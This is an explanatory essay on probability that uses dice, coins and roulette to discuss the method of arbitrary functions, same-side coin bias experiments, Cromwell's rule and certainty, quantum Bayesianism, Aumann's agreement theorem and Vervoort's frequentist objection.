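The person may consider some values in the range more likely than others. Suppose the density, the probability per sector of turn, rises to a single peak of height h and then falls. Such a density is a stack of even layers, each covering its own range. In each layer, the length that falls on a given number differs from one sixth of the layer's length by at most 5/6 of a sector, so the number's final probability differs from 1/6 by at most 5h/6. A low, broad density with one peak therefore gives nearly equal probabilities, whatever its exact shape.

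A hard flick produces a broad density. If friction slows the pointer at a constant rate, the total turn is proportional to the square of the starting speed, so someone who knows the speed to within 5 per cent knows the turn to within about 10 per cent. For a gentle flick of about 15 sectors, that leaves a range of three sectors, and half the numbers may be impossible. A flick ten times as fast turns the pointer about 1,500 sectors and leaves a range of 300. If all speeds within the 5 per cent are equally probable, every number has a probability within 0.003 of 1/6.

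### The method of arbitrary functions

Mathematicians call this argument the method of arbitrary functions, after the function that spreads probability over the starting conditions. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré introduced it in an 1896 book on probability, using a roulette wheel with alternating red and black arcs. According to *Less is Different* (2011), the probability of red tends to 0.5 as the number of arcs grows, however the wheel spins and slows. *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2024) states that at high speeds, any smooth enough distribution of starting speeds makes the outcomes approximately equally probable. Narrower arcs and faster spins have the same effect because both put more arcs within the range of uncertainty.

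According to *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013), the philosopher Johannes von Kries argued before Poincaré's proof that on a wheel with equal and infinitely small black and white slots, the ball would be as likely to fall into one slot as into its neighbour. Poincaré's proof concerns an object that moves round a circle from an uncertain position Y at a steady but uncertain speed X. After time t it has reached tX + Y, less any full circles. If X and Y have a joint density, the distribution of the object's position approaches the uniform distribution as t grows. For example, a pointer that starts from a known place at a speed somewhere between 1 and 1.1 sectors a second could be anywhere in a range of nine sectors after 90 seconds, and of 61 sectors after 610 seconds. Émile Borel and Maurice Fréchet extended the proof to other classes of density. Eberhard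 Hopf then applied the idea to systems that lose energy, as a bouncing die does.

Despite its name, the method of arbitrary functions requires a density that changes little over one full circle. If a croupier is skilled enough to stop the pointer in an odd sector every time, the density is zero over every even sector. Even numbers then never come up, though the croupier's turns may range over a thousand sectors.

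Where that condition holds, people can disagree about the start and nearly agree about the result. Suppose one person spreads probability evenly over total turns from 0 to 600 sectors, while another thinks long turns are more likely and uses a density that rises steadily from zero. The first person gives every number a probability of 1/6, while the second gives the 1 a probability of 0.1653 and the 6 a probability of 0.1681.

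*Poincaré's Odds* (2012) credits Poincaré with a way of making some probabilities objective, since one can reasonably suppose that red has probability 1/2 without knowing how somebody set the wheel in motion. The philosopher de Canson has disputed that such probabilities are objective enough. Caves, Fuchs and Schack's remark about coins applies here too: the method turns one probability distribution into another, so it still needs a judgement about the starting conditions. But a person has to judge only that nothing about the flick favours particular sectors over their neighbours, which is much weaker than judging all total turns equally probable.

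The judgement fails for anyone who can measure the starting conditions well. *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (2012) points out that casinos, in removing systematic bias from their wheels, make them so mechanically perfect that a gambler can use the regularity to predict where the ball will land. One experimenter with a private wheel measured the speed of the ball relative to the wheel and correctly predicted which half of the wheel it would land in. On a European wheel, which has 37 numbers, knowing the correct half raises the probability of each number in that half from 1/37 to about 1/18 and reduces the others to 0.

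### The same coin flips, with and without the starting side

A tossed coin resembles a pointer with two sectors, one for each side facing up. If the sectors are equal and the number of half turns is uncertain enough, heads has a probability of 1/2. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery argued that the sectors are not quite equal when a person tosses the coin. The thumb makes the coin's spin axis change direction in flight, and because of this wobble, the side that started on top faces up for slightly more than half of the time. They measured the wobble of typical tosses using coins with ribbons attached and high-speed film of 27 flips, and predicted that a coin lands on its starting side with a probability of about 0.51.

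Most of the famous coin records cannot be used to test this prediction. Pearson got 12,012 tails in 24,000 flips and John Kerrich got 5,067 heads in 10,000, but neither record shows which side was up at the start. In a series of 40,000 flips from 2009, Janet Larwood always started with heads up and got heads 10,231 times in 20,000. Priscilla Ku always started with tails up and got tails 10,014 times in 20,000. Larwood's excess is more than three standard deviations, while Ku's is negligible.

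In *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias with 350,757 flips. Forty-eight people, nearly all of them co-authors, tossed 44 kinds of coin. Five students contributed at least 15,000 flips each for their bachelor's theses, 35 people took part in flipping marathons of up to 12 hours, and seven more joined after a call on Twitter. They flipped in sequences of 100, choosing the first starting side at random. Each tosser caught the coin in the hand, noted the side on top, and started the next flip from that side. They repeated any flip they failed to catch, and filmed the sequences so that others could check them.

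| | Count | Share | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 175,421 | 0.5001 | 0.4985 to 0.5018 |
| Same side as at the start | 178,079 | 0.5077 | 0.5060 to 0.5094 |

If both probabilities were exactly one half, each count would have a standard deviation of about 296. The number of heads is 43 above half the flips, while the number of same-side landings is 2,700 above half, or nine standard deviations. The shares are compatible because the coins started heads up about as often as tails up. For someone who does not know the starting side, the probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.508 + 0.5 × 0.492 = 0.5.

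By the logarithmic score, someone who knows the starting side and always gives it 0.5077 gains about 0.00012 per flip over someone who says one half, or about 42 over the whole record. Bartoš and colleagues compared the wobble hypothesis with no same-side bias and found the data 1.8 × 10¹⁷ times as probable under the wobble hypothesis, a ratio whose natural logarithm is about 40. The ratio falls to 2,359 once the calculation allows for differences between people, because a few strongly biased tossers can then account for part of the excess of same-side landings. The same kind of comparison for a bias towards heads or tails favours no bias by a factor of about 5.5.

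According to Bartoš and colleagues, a person who knows the starting side and bets a dollar on each of 1,000 coin tosses would gain 19 dollars on average. A casino would gain 27 dollars on the same stakes at single-zero roulette.

The tossers differed a great deal. The lowest share of same-side landings was 0.487, from 1,600 flips. This is only one standard deviation below one half, so it gives no reason to suspect an opposite bias. The highest was 0.601, from 2,800 flips, more than ten standard deviations above one half. The bias shrank with practice. In a model that follows each person over time, the average probability of a same-side landing is 0.515 at the beginning, and about 10,000 flips, or ten hours of tossing, may be enough to make the bias almost disappear. People may learn to toss with less wobble, though the experimenters cannot rule out fatigue or waning attention.

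The main weakness of the experiment is that the tossers knew the hypothesis, so some of them could have influenced the results. The films show that they made the flips they reported, but are not good enough to measure the wobble. Four people had shares above 0.53, and McGaw, a teacher and video maker who ran an informal replication, noticed that the most biased tossers' technique looked worse. Without those four, the overall share drops to 0.506, which is still far from what chance would explain. McGaw's data, ten flips each from 820 people, gave 0.5087. That agrees well with the main result, but it is only about 1.6 standard deviations above one half and would prove little by itself.

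Each flip began with the side that had just landed up, so the flips are not exchangeable. A coin that lands heads starts the next flip heads up, so two successive results match with a probability of about 0.508. Someone given only the sequence of heads and tails could have discovered the effect from the order of the results but not from the totals.

### The starting position of a die

For a die, we can ask how much the face on top at the start affects the face on top at the end. Strzalko and colleagues simulated a uniform, sharp-edged die as a rigid body. Its starting position, orientation, velocity and spin together determine the final face, so the possible starts divide into regions, one for each face. For the pointer, the starts that end on 3 form strips one sector wide that recur every six sectors. The die's regions are far more complicated, and the starts on the boundaries between them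 would leave it balanced on an edge.

They call a throw predictable if almost every start is surrounded by a zone, however small, where every start leads to the same face. Someone who can set the start precisely enough to stay inside the zone can repeat the result. Dice are predictable in this sense, although the required precision is usually far beyond a human hand. The word therefore describes the mechanics of the throw, not whether anyone at the table can predict it.

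The shape of the boundaries between outcomes determines how much a more precise measurement improves prediction. If the pointer's total turn is measured with an error of up to 0.05 sectors, the result is uncertain whenever the turn lies within 0.05 of a boundary, which is a tenth of all turns. Cutting the error to 0.005 cuts this fraction to a hundredth. In general, the uncertain fraction is proportional to a power of the error. The exponent is 1 for smooth boundaries and less than 1 for fractal ones, which look jagged at every scale. With an exponent of 0.5, measuring ten times as precisely would reduce the uncertain fraction only by a factor of about three.

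In *Randomness of the tossed coin*, Kapitaniak (2012) explains that if a coin does not bounce, smooth boundaries separate the starting conditions that give heads from those that give tails. Each bounce makes these boundaries more complicated, but they would become fractal only after infinitely many bounces, and real coins and dice lose energy and stop after a few. In *How random is dice tossing?*, Nagler (2008) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler object, a barbell with two marked ends that can come to rest in only two positions. How predictable its result is depends on its starting conditions and on how much energy it loses as it bounces.

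Strzalko and colleagues call a throw fair by dynamics if, near any starting condition, equal shares of the starting conditions lead to each face. By this standard a perfectly symmetrical die is not fair, because at realistic energies it is more likely to land on the face that started lowest, so the number that started on top is more likely to come up. The probabilities approach 1/6 only when the die spins fast and bounces many times, which a throw from a hand or a cup cannot achieve.

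Inside Science's *Dice Rolls are Not Completely Random* (2012) describes a later study by the group, which compared the model with dice filmed at 1,500 frames a second. The initial position mattered most, and air resistance was negligible. Dice cannot easily slide on a rough table, so they tumble more and the result is harder to predict. Dice bounce fewer times on smooth or soft tables, and the films showed that a die often keeps the same face up after a bounce. According to the article, the starting number has a slight advantage, but Kapitaniak did not know how a gambler could use it in a casino.

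Films by Kinney and colleagues suggest why a die's starting position might still affect the result. In 232 rolls of unweighted and fully weighted cubes, most dice changed their top face about 10 to 25 times a second and came to rest in roughly 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, or about 5 to 40 changes per roll. If a pointer on a circle of six numbered sectors is equally likely to stop at any of 37 consecutive sectors, which is six full circles and one more sector, one number still has a probability about 0.023 above 1/6. The comparison with a die is rough because a die does not go through its faces in a fixed order.

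A small effect in a simulation still needs a test with real throws. Simulations by Kinney and colleagues reproduced the large effect of weighted corners but disagreed with real throws on finer details. They predicted more face changes for heavier dice, which the films did not show. They also predicted that a balanced cube with weights behind two opposite faces would show those faces more often, but 21,925 real rolls suggested that it shows them slightly less often. If the advantage of the starting face were as small as the coin's, 0.008, an experimenter would need about 20,000 throws with recorded starting faces to detect it at three standard deviations.

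Watching the die in motion gives a different kind of partial knowledge. Dimitriadis and colleagues painted the six faces in different colours, threw the die 123 times from a height of 15 cm into a white box, and filmed it at 120 frames a second. They tried to predict its orientation from the preceding frames. One method searched the other throws for similar moments and averaged what had happened next. In the throws whose results they present, the predictions were good up to about a tenth of a second ahead and better than a long-run average up to about a second ahead. Two of the three methods had learned from the same throw they predicted, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a spectator could do. Predictions for the next few frames improved as the die lost energy. Someone who began by giving each face a probability of one sixth would therefore have reason to change those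 probabilities before the die stopped.

### How much detail to use

Bartoš and colleagues' flips support several probabilities, each tested against the flips it applies to.

| What a person knows | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the start | Heads | 0.500 |
| The starting side | Same side | 0.508 |
| The starting side, and that the tosser is a beginner | Same side | 0.515 |
| The starting side, and that the tosser is the one with the highest share | Same side | 0.601 |

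Each of these figures is correct for the information it is based on. A referee who hides the coin until the toss can promise both captains a probability of one half, and a captain who glimpses the starting side can reasonably prefer that side. The captain's bet is the same whether we call this a different experiment or the same toss with more information.

Each added detail leaves fewer flips to learn from, so more detail does not always improve the estimate. The 0.601 figure comes from fewer than 1 per cent of the flips and is the highest of 48, so luck has probably raised it. A better estimate for this tosser's next flip combines the personal record with the other participants' results. Across people, the probability of a same-side landing averages about 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Weighting the two sources by their precision gives a probability of about 0.58. The same calculation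 raises the lowest share from 0.487 to just under 0.50. Even 0.58 may be too high for the tosser's next flip, since most participants became less biased with practice.

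## A die whose result is certain

Someone who knew exactly how a die left the hand, and could do the mechanics, would give one face probability 1 instead of giving each face one sixth. This is a degenerate measure, and the friend also used one after lifting the cup.

### Three ways to be certain

A person can become certain of a die's result by examining the die. If they find a six on every face, as on a joke die, they expect a six from every throw. They could also be certain if they knew exactly how the die was thrown. Caves and colleagues accept that such complete knowledge would make the result of a coin toss certain. The friend becomes certain by looking at the die after it has landed.

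All three people assign probability 1 to a six on this throw. If the die is thrown again in an unknown way, the owner of the joke die still assigns probability 1 to a six, while the other two return to 1/6 if the die is symmetrical, or to 0.5 if it is the weighted one. The probabilities of the six faces on a single throw therefore do not determine the reason for the certainty.

### The die under the cup

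Now suppose the die has landed on six but the cup still covers it. The result is fixed, but the guest has not looked and so has no reason to change the uniform measure. *Subjective probability* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a coin that someone has flipped and slapped against their wrist. The coin has already landed heads or tails, and not knowing which is a fact about the person, not the coin.

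The guest knows that anyone who lifts the cup will have one of six degenerate measures, and considers all six equally likely. The guest therefore assigns a six the probability 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0 = 1/6, the same as for a fresh throw. After seeing a six, however, the guest assigns probability 1 to seeing a six at a second look, whereas the probability of a six on a second throw of a fair die would still be 1/6.

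*Two faces of probability*, a page from the Cambridge statistics project Understanding Uncertainty, treats the two situations as different kinds of probability. Before the throw, the uncertainty seems to come from real unpredictability, and after it only from lack of knowledge. The philosopher Ian Hacking called probability "Janus-faced" for this reason. According to the page, the distinction rarely matters in practice because the mathematics is the same. For a die, the boundary between the two kinds is also unclear, since someone who knew exactly how the throw started could be certain of the result while the die was still in the air.

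### Bets and new evidence

The uniform and loaded measures give every face positive probability, so neither rules out any outcome, while the degenerate measure on six rules out the other five. It gives probability 1 to the 32 events that include six and 0 to the other 32.

Someone who assigns probability 1 to six should accept a bet on six at any odds. Suppose the bet wins one cent if the throw is a six and loses 1,000 euros otherwise. The expected gain is one cent if six has probability 1, but a probability of 0.999 gives an expected loss of about 99 cents. Many people who call themselves certain would refuse the bet, which suggests that their probability is high but less than 1.

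Conditioning on new evidence cannot change this measure. If an event B includes six, then P(B) and P(six | B) are both 1. If B excludes six, then P(B) is 0 and the conditional probabilities are undefined, as they were for "odd". Suppose a buyer completely trusts the label on a joke die and then throws a three. Conditioning gives no new probabilities, so the buyer has to choose a new measure.

Some theories, including one by the philosopher Karl Popper, avoid the problem by treating conditional probabilities as basic. The buyer could then already have a value for P(three | not six), even though "not six" had probability 0. But the buyer would have to supply that value separately, because the degenerate measure doesn't determine it. A person certain of a six may think the other five faces equally likely if the six fails to appear, or may expect a one.

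Certainty about a hypothesis is just as hard to shift, as Caticha's *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) proves. If a hypothesis already has probability 1, taking it as known adds nothing, so the data are as probable given the hypothesis as they were without it. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the prior probability of 1 by a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 1. Caticha's example is somebody who is certain that Jupiter has no moons, and who may decide not to look through the telescope, or may look and take the bright spots for optical illusions.

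### Certainty and the hypothesis of certainty

Being certain of a six is different from thinking that the die might be one that always shows a six. Suppose a drawer contains a fair die, the loaded die that shows a six half the time, and a joke die with six on every face. Someone takes one without looking and gives each die a probability of 1/3. For that person, the probability of a six on the first throw is (1/6 + 1/2 + 1) / 3 = 5/9, even though one of the three hypotheses makes a six certain.

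If the first throw is a six, Bayes' theorem multiplies the equal weights by 1/6, 1/2 and 1. The products are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 6, so the weights become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If it is any other face, the multipliers are that face's probabilities, 1/6, 1/10 and 0, and the weights become 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

| What the person has seen | Fair | Loaded | All sixes | Probability that the next throw is a six |
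|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.556 |
| One six | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.767 |
| One throw of another face | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.292 |
| Ten sixes | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Ten sixes, then a three | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | 0 | 0.500 |

A single three rules out the joke die, but no number of sixes can prove it, because the loaded die could also have produced them. After ten sixes, the person with three hypotheses is nearly as confident as the buyer who trusted the label. If a three then appears, this person, unlike the buyer, had given it a probability of about 1 in 10,000 and so can easily switch to the loaded die.

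Someone who had left out the joke die would have the opposite problem. If they gave the fair die and the loaded die weights of one half each, the probability of another six would be only 0.5 even after a hundred sixes in a row. If they had also included the joke die, with a starting probability of one in a million, it would have become the most probable of the three after 19 sixes.

### Cromwell's rule

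The British statistician Dennis Lindley advised against probabilities of 0 and 1 and named the advice after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* says that one should give probability 1 only to what logic can show to be true, and 0 only to what logic can show to be false. Pruss (2021) uses the theory of relativity to explain why. If a person initially gives the theory probability 0, no evidence to which that person gave a positive probability can raise the theory's probability.

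*Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes the point with odds. A probability of 1 corresponds to infinite odds. In the drawer example, each six doubles the odds of the joke die against the loaded one, but no finite number of doublings makes finite odds infinite.

The advice is hard to follow strictly, because ordinary conditioning breaks it. Anyone who conditions on "the throw was a three" gives that event probability 1. Following the advice means allowing for misreading the die. Suppose the person at the drawer misreads one throw in a hundred and is equally likely to mistake a face for any of the other five. After a first throw that looks like a three, the probability that the die is the joke die is 0.007 instead of 0. Likewise, a friend who would have given every face probability 1/6 and now sees a six should give the six probability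 0.99.

Choosing an outcome space is another problem. A die can come to rest leaning against a book, so the numbers 1 to 6 leave out a possible outcome. A person can add "no face on top" and give it a small probability, but cannot list everything that might happen.

With infinitely many outcomes, the rule can be impossible to satisfy. *Is the Reality Criterion Analytic?* (Glick and Boge, 2019) mentions a dart with a perfectly sharp tip. The probability that it hits any particular point on the board is 0, but it will hit one of them. If someone could throw a fair die forever, every particular infinite sequence of results would also have probability 0, yet one of them would occur. In such cases an event with probability 0 can happen, and an event with probability 1 can fail to happen.

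One proposed repair gives each series an infinitesimal probability, larger than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Glick and Boge note that the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued against this for coin tosses. To apply his argument to a die, let p be the probability that every throw is a six. This happens if the first throw and all the later ones are sixes. The later throws are also an endless series of throws of a fair die, so the probability that they are all sixes should also be p. Then p = p/6, which is true only if p is 0. A defender of infinitesimals has to deny that the two series have the same probability. *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) gives a more general proof that if there are enough possibilities, no assignment can give them all a positive probability, even with infinitesimals and much weaker axioms.

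Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, report two decision experiments in which participants seemed to raise probabilities from 0, which ordinary conditioning cannot do. The paper proposes a different calculus, borrowed from quantum mechanics, that can. A simpler possibility is that some people say 0 when they mean "very small", and ordinary conditioning can raise a very small probability a long way.

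### Whether probability 1 is a fact or a belief

When the friend gives a six probability 1, the die shows a six and the friend has no doubt of it. Caves and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan White, who distinguished the certainty of a fact from the certainty a person feels. A gambler can feel certain that red will turn up next without its being certain that it will. A gambler with no doubt at all gives red probability 1, and this degenerate measure satisfies the axioms just as well as the friend's does.

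Caves and colleagues hold that a probability of 1 is always a belief. On their view, "a six has probability 1" is neither true nor false, unlike "the throw is a six". They defend this in the hardest case, quantum mechanics, where a physicist can prepare a particle so that the theory assigns probability 1 to one result of a measurement. On a common view, the facts about the preparation guarantee that result, whatever anyone believes. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen proposed that if we can predict a quantity with certainty without disturbing the system, something in reality corresponds to that quantity. The philosopher Tim Maudlin holds that this principle is true by the meaning of its words, because a system that is certain to do something must have a physical state that entails it.

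Glick and Boge reply that Maudlin assumes what he has to prove. Someone who thinks probabilities are beliefs takes "it is certain" to mean that some person is certain, which implies nothing about the physical state. Even well-founded certainty about a result does not require a present cause of that result. They imagine an oracle who can see the result of a future random process and is therefore right to be certain of it, although nothing in the system yet determines it.

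Caves and colleagues also argue from physics, adapting a proof by the philosopher Allen Stairs. Two particles are prepared together and then separated by a large distance. By measuring the first, a physicist can predict with probability 1 how the second will respond to certain yes-or-no measurements, which come in groups of three with exactly one yes in each. If something at the second particle guarantees each predicted answer, and the choice of measurement on the first cannot affect the second, then every such measurement must have had a fixed answer beforehand. But there is a set of 57 measurements, forming 40 overlapping groups of three, for which no assignment of answers gives every group exactly one yes. One has to give up either the guarantee or the assumption that a distant choice makes no difference, and Caves and colleagues give up the guarantee.

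Timpson (2008), in *Quantum Bayesianism*, pointed out that quantum Bayesians seem committed to awkward statements such as "I am certain that p, but it is not certain that p", which sound like "It is raining, but I don't believe it". *In defence of non-ontic accounts of quantum states* (2012) adds that on their view nobody can know that p is true, even when they are certain of it, and that it is hard to see how this could be coherent. Caves and colleagues had considered a physicist who expects the same result every time and keeps getting it. They wrote that he would bet his life on the next result, though "nature might choose to surprise him anyway".

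Fuchs has since taken the idea further. In *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, Fuchs and Stacey (2025) compare a prediction with probability 1 to a person's complete faith that their partner will never cheat. The partner may still cheat. *Ideas Abandoned en Route to QBism* (2019) reports Caves's confirmation that he does not subscribe to this later view. Barnum (2010), a physicist sympathetic to it, accepts in *Quantum knowledge, quantum belief, quantum reality* that probabilities are personal but argues that in some situations one of them can still be objectively correct.

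An ordinary die is an easier case, because the number on top is there whether or not anyone looks. Both sides can agree that this physical fact makes the friend's bet a winning one, and that the guest, who cannot see the number, need not assign probability 1 to a six.

### A digit of pi

A person can be uncertain of a result even when no physical fact is missing. If we write pi in base six and add 1 to each digit after the point, we get a sequence that looks like a record of die throws: 1, 6, 1, 4, 4, 1, 1, 6 and so on. The definition of pi determines the ten-millionth entry, yet most people would give each number from 1 to 6 a probability of 1/6 for it. Someone who knows exactly how a die left the hand but hasn't calculated the result is in the same position. They would assign the degenerate measure only after doing the calculation.

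The usual theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires anything that follows logically from what a person knows to have probability 1. Savage noticed that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In 1967 Hacking called the problem "entirely general", since it concerns every logical consequence of what a person knows. The six numbers can still serve as an outcome space, as for a die, and probabilities of 1/6 satisfy the axioms there. The conflict appears only when the person includes the arithmetic that determines the entry.

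Cromwell's rule allows probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical truths and falsehoods, but it is unclear whether this exception covers a truth that nobody has yet worked out. *Logical Induction* (2016) states the natural extension of the rule, to avoid 0 and 1 for any mathematical sentence not yet proved or disproved. The paper studies methods that keep revising the probabilities of such sentences as they compute, and that no practical betting strategy can exploit without limit. These methods do not always follow the extended rule, but in the long run they never give probability 0 to a sentence that cannot be disproved.

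Suppose a ticket costs 16.7 cents and pays one euro if the ten-millionth entry is a six. Someone who has not computed the entry expects to gain nothing by buying the ticket. If they compute it first, they would buy the ticket only if the entry is a six, and would then gain 83.3 cents. Before the computation, the probability of a six is 1/6, so computing the entry is worth about 14 cents. If the computation costs more than that, it is better to leave the probability at 1/6.

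## Several observers of the same throw

A fair die has landed under the cup. The friend lifts the edge, looks at the face, and whispers to a neighbour only whether the number is even or odd. The guest hears nothing. All three know that the die is fair, and the guest knows that the friend has seen the face and that the neighbour knows whether the number is even or odd. Each of them can state a probability that the die shows a six.

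### Information as a division of the outcomes

One can describe what a person learns by dividing the outcome space into cells, with two outcomes in the same cell if the person cannot tell them apart. The guest has one cell containing all six numbers. The neighbour has two, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, and the friend has six cells of one number each. Whatever the die shows, the result lies in exactly one cell of each division. Conditioning the uniform measure on that cell gives the person's probabilities. For a six they are:

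| Number on top | Guest | Neighbour | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 5 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

The cells have to reflect what the person would have heard after every possible result. Suppose the guest has bet on six and knows that the friend will name, at random, a face that is neither on top nor the six. The friend says, "It isn't the one." If the six is on top, the friend had five faces to choose from and names the 1 with probability 1/5. If the 2, 3, 4 or 5 is on top, the friend had only four, and the probability is 1/4. By Bayes' theorem, the six therefore stays at 1/6, and each of the other four faces rises to 5/24. Striking out the 1 and rescaling would wrongly give the six a probability of 1/5. This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a losing door, with six doors instead of three. Cells can describe it only in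 a larger outcome space that includes the friend's remark.

### Averages and scores

Before the whisper, the neighbour's probability of a six was equally likely to become 1/3 or 0, and the average of the two is 1/6, the guest's probability. The same holds for any event A and any division into cells B₁, B₂ and so on:

P(A) = P(A | B₁) × P(B₁) + P(A | B₂) × P(B₂) + …

Each product is the probability that A occurs and the result lies in that cell. The cells do not overlap and together cover the whole outcome space, so the products add up to P(A). The rule also applies to the neighbour and the friend. After hearing "even", the neighbour thinks the friend's probability of a six is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3, which averages 1/3. A guest who expects a look under the cup to raise the probability of a six on average should therefore raise it at once. Friedman and Shimony's paradox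 arose because the maximum entropy method broke this rule.

More information also improves the expected logarithmic score. The guest gives the actual face a probability of 1/6 and so has a loss of ln 6, or 1.79. The neighbour has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, and the friend has none. The whisper therefore reduces the expected loss by ln 2, or 0.69, which is the entropy of the answer to "even or odd?" before one hears it. With the loaded die, for which an even number has probability 0.7, the same whisper would reduce the expected loss by only 0.61.

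On a single yes-or-no question, however, the better informed person can do worse. The guest gave "not a six" a probability of 5/6, and the neighbour gave it 2/3. If the die shows a two or a four, which happens a third of the time, the guest loses 0.18 and the neighbour loses 0.41. But over all throws, the guest loses 0.45 on average and the neighbour 0.32.

### When to adopt another person's probability

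If the neighbour says "one third", the guest should switch to 1/3, because the neighbour gives that answer exactly when the number is even. In general, suppose another person and I started from the same measure, and their cells subdivide mine. The results for which they say x form a group of their whole cells. The event has probability x given each of these cells, so by the averaging rule it has probability x given the group.

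*A Probability Conundrum* (Gilbey, 2018) gives an example with two red and two black cards, face down. One player looks at the top card and then assigns probability 1/3 or 2/3 to the second card being black. The other player assigns 1/2 until the first player announces a number, and should then adopt that number.

Adopting the speaker's probability is a mistake if the listener knows something that the speaker doesn't. Suppose the die shows a six, and a waiter has overheard only whether the number is at least four. The neighbour knows that the number is even, and the waiter knows that it is 4, 5 or 6, so both give a six a probability of 1/3. When they tell each other their probabilities, each can infer what the other heard, since hearing the opposite would have led the other to give a six a probability of 0. Only 4 and 6 remain possible, and both people move to 1/2. Averaging their probabilities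 would have left them at 1/3.

Adopting a speaker's probability is also a mistake if the speaker started from a different measure. A neighbour who wrongly thinks the die is the loaded one will say 5/7 after hearing "even". A guest who knows about this error should infer only that the number is even, and answer 1/3.

Giffin (2007), in *Updating Probabilities*, describes a professor who throws a loaded three-sided die ten times and shows each of three students how often one side came up. In the original, the professor also gives a hint about the bias. Without the hint, and with a flat prior over measures, the students' probabilities for the next throw are easy to calculate. If the counts are five, three and two, they are:

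| Information | Side 1 | Side 2 | Side 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side 1 came up five times | 0.462 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Side 2 came up three times | 0.346 | 0.308 | 0.346 |
| Side 3 came up twice | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.231 |
| All three counts | 0.462 | 0.308 | 0.231 |

Once the students see one another's papers, they all agree. Averaging their three original probabilities for side 1 would have given 0.397, which is too low for anyone who has seen the counts.

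### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the mathematician Robert Aumann (1976) proved a general result about such exchanges. If two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

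The proof needs little more than the averaging rule.

1. Let C be the smallest set of outcomes that contains the actual result and consists of whole cells for both people. Anything that is common knowledge between them is true throughout C.
2. Suppose it is common knowledge that the neighbour's probability for A is x. Then the neighbour's probability is x in every one of the neighbour's cells inside C, so P(A | C) = x.
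3. Suppose it is also common knowledge that the waiter's probability is y. By the same argument, P(A | C) = y.
4. Therefore x = y.

The last step works only because both people calculate P(A | C) with the same prior. Before anyone speaks, the guest and the neighbour can give A different probabilities without contradicting the theorem, because the neighbour's probability is not common knowledge. The guest has a single cell, so C is the whole outcome space, and the neighbour's probability is 1/3 in one half of it and 0 in the other. Once the neighbour says the probability aloud, it becomes common knowledge, and the guest's probability has to change.

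In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two people with the same prior and finitely many cells will reach the same probability for an event if they keep announcing their current probabilities. They may still not learn everything the other knows. Suppose the neighbour sees one of two fair dice and the waiter sees the other. Each gives an even total a probability of 1/2, whatever their own die shows, so they already agree and learn nothing from announcing it. If they named the faces instead, both would know whether the total is even.

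Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who see another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. They also point out that the theorem rests on strong assumptions. Real people seldom have common knowledge of each other's probabilities and may not share a prior. The person who accepts every measurement of a die but suspects its thrower of favouring sixes can still disagree with the inspector after they have shared all their evidence. The theorem does not establish whether they should have started from the same measure.

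### Vervoort's objection

In September 2026 Vervoort rejected this description of the guest, the neighbour and the friend as people with different information about one event. He follows Richard von Mises, an Austrian mathematician who argued in a 1928 book that probability theory concerns only mass phenomena and repeated events. Von Mises called an endless series of results a collective if the relative frequency of each result approaches a limit, and if that limit stays the same in any part of the series selected without using the selected results themselves, such as every third throw or every throw that follows a six. He defined the probability of a result as this limit, so probabilities exist only within a collective.

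Vervoort drops the infinite series and the condition about selections, and requires only that the frequency settle within a stated margin as the trials go on. He divides the conditions of the experiment into the die, the hand that starts the throw, and the table and eye that register the result, so a change in any of these makes a different experiment.

Vervoort's main example is Alice, whose fast camera captures the die just before it stops. People at the table give a six a probability of 1/6, and Alice gives it 1 or 0, so the probability seems to depend on what each person knows. Vervoort replies that they are describing different events. The people at the table mean a six in an ordinary throw, while Alice means a six in a throw for which a camera registered a six a microsecond earlier. A machine can measure both probabilities. For the second, it throws the die repeatedly, selects the throws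 in which the camera registered a six, and counts how many of those end as sixes.

The same machine, which has no beliefs, can produce the numbers of all three people at the cup as frequencies. In 6,000 throws, about 1,000 will be sixes, a frequency of 1/6. If a sensor marks the even throws, it will mark about 3,000, and about 1/3 of those will be sixes. All of the roughly 1,000 throws that the camera marks as sixes will be sixes, a frequency of 1.

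Vervoort suspects that people mistake a condition of the experiment for somebody's state of mind because "if it is given that the camera shows a six" sounds like "if somebody knows that the camera shows a six". He made the argument earlier in *The interpretation of quantum mechanics and of probability* (2011), where "objective" means being the same for all observers who perform the same experiment.

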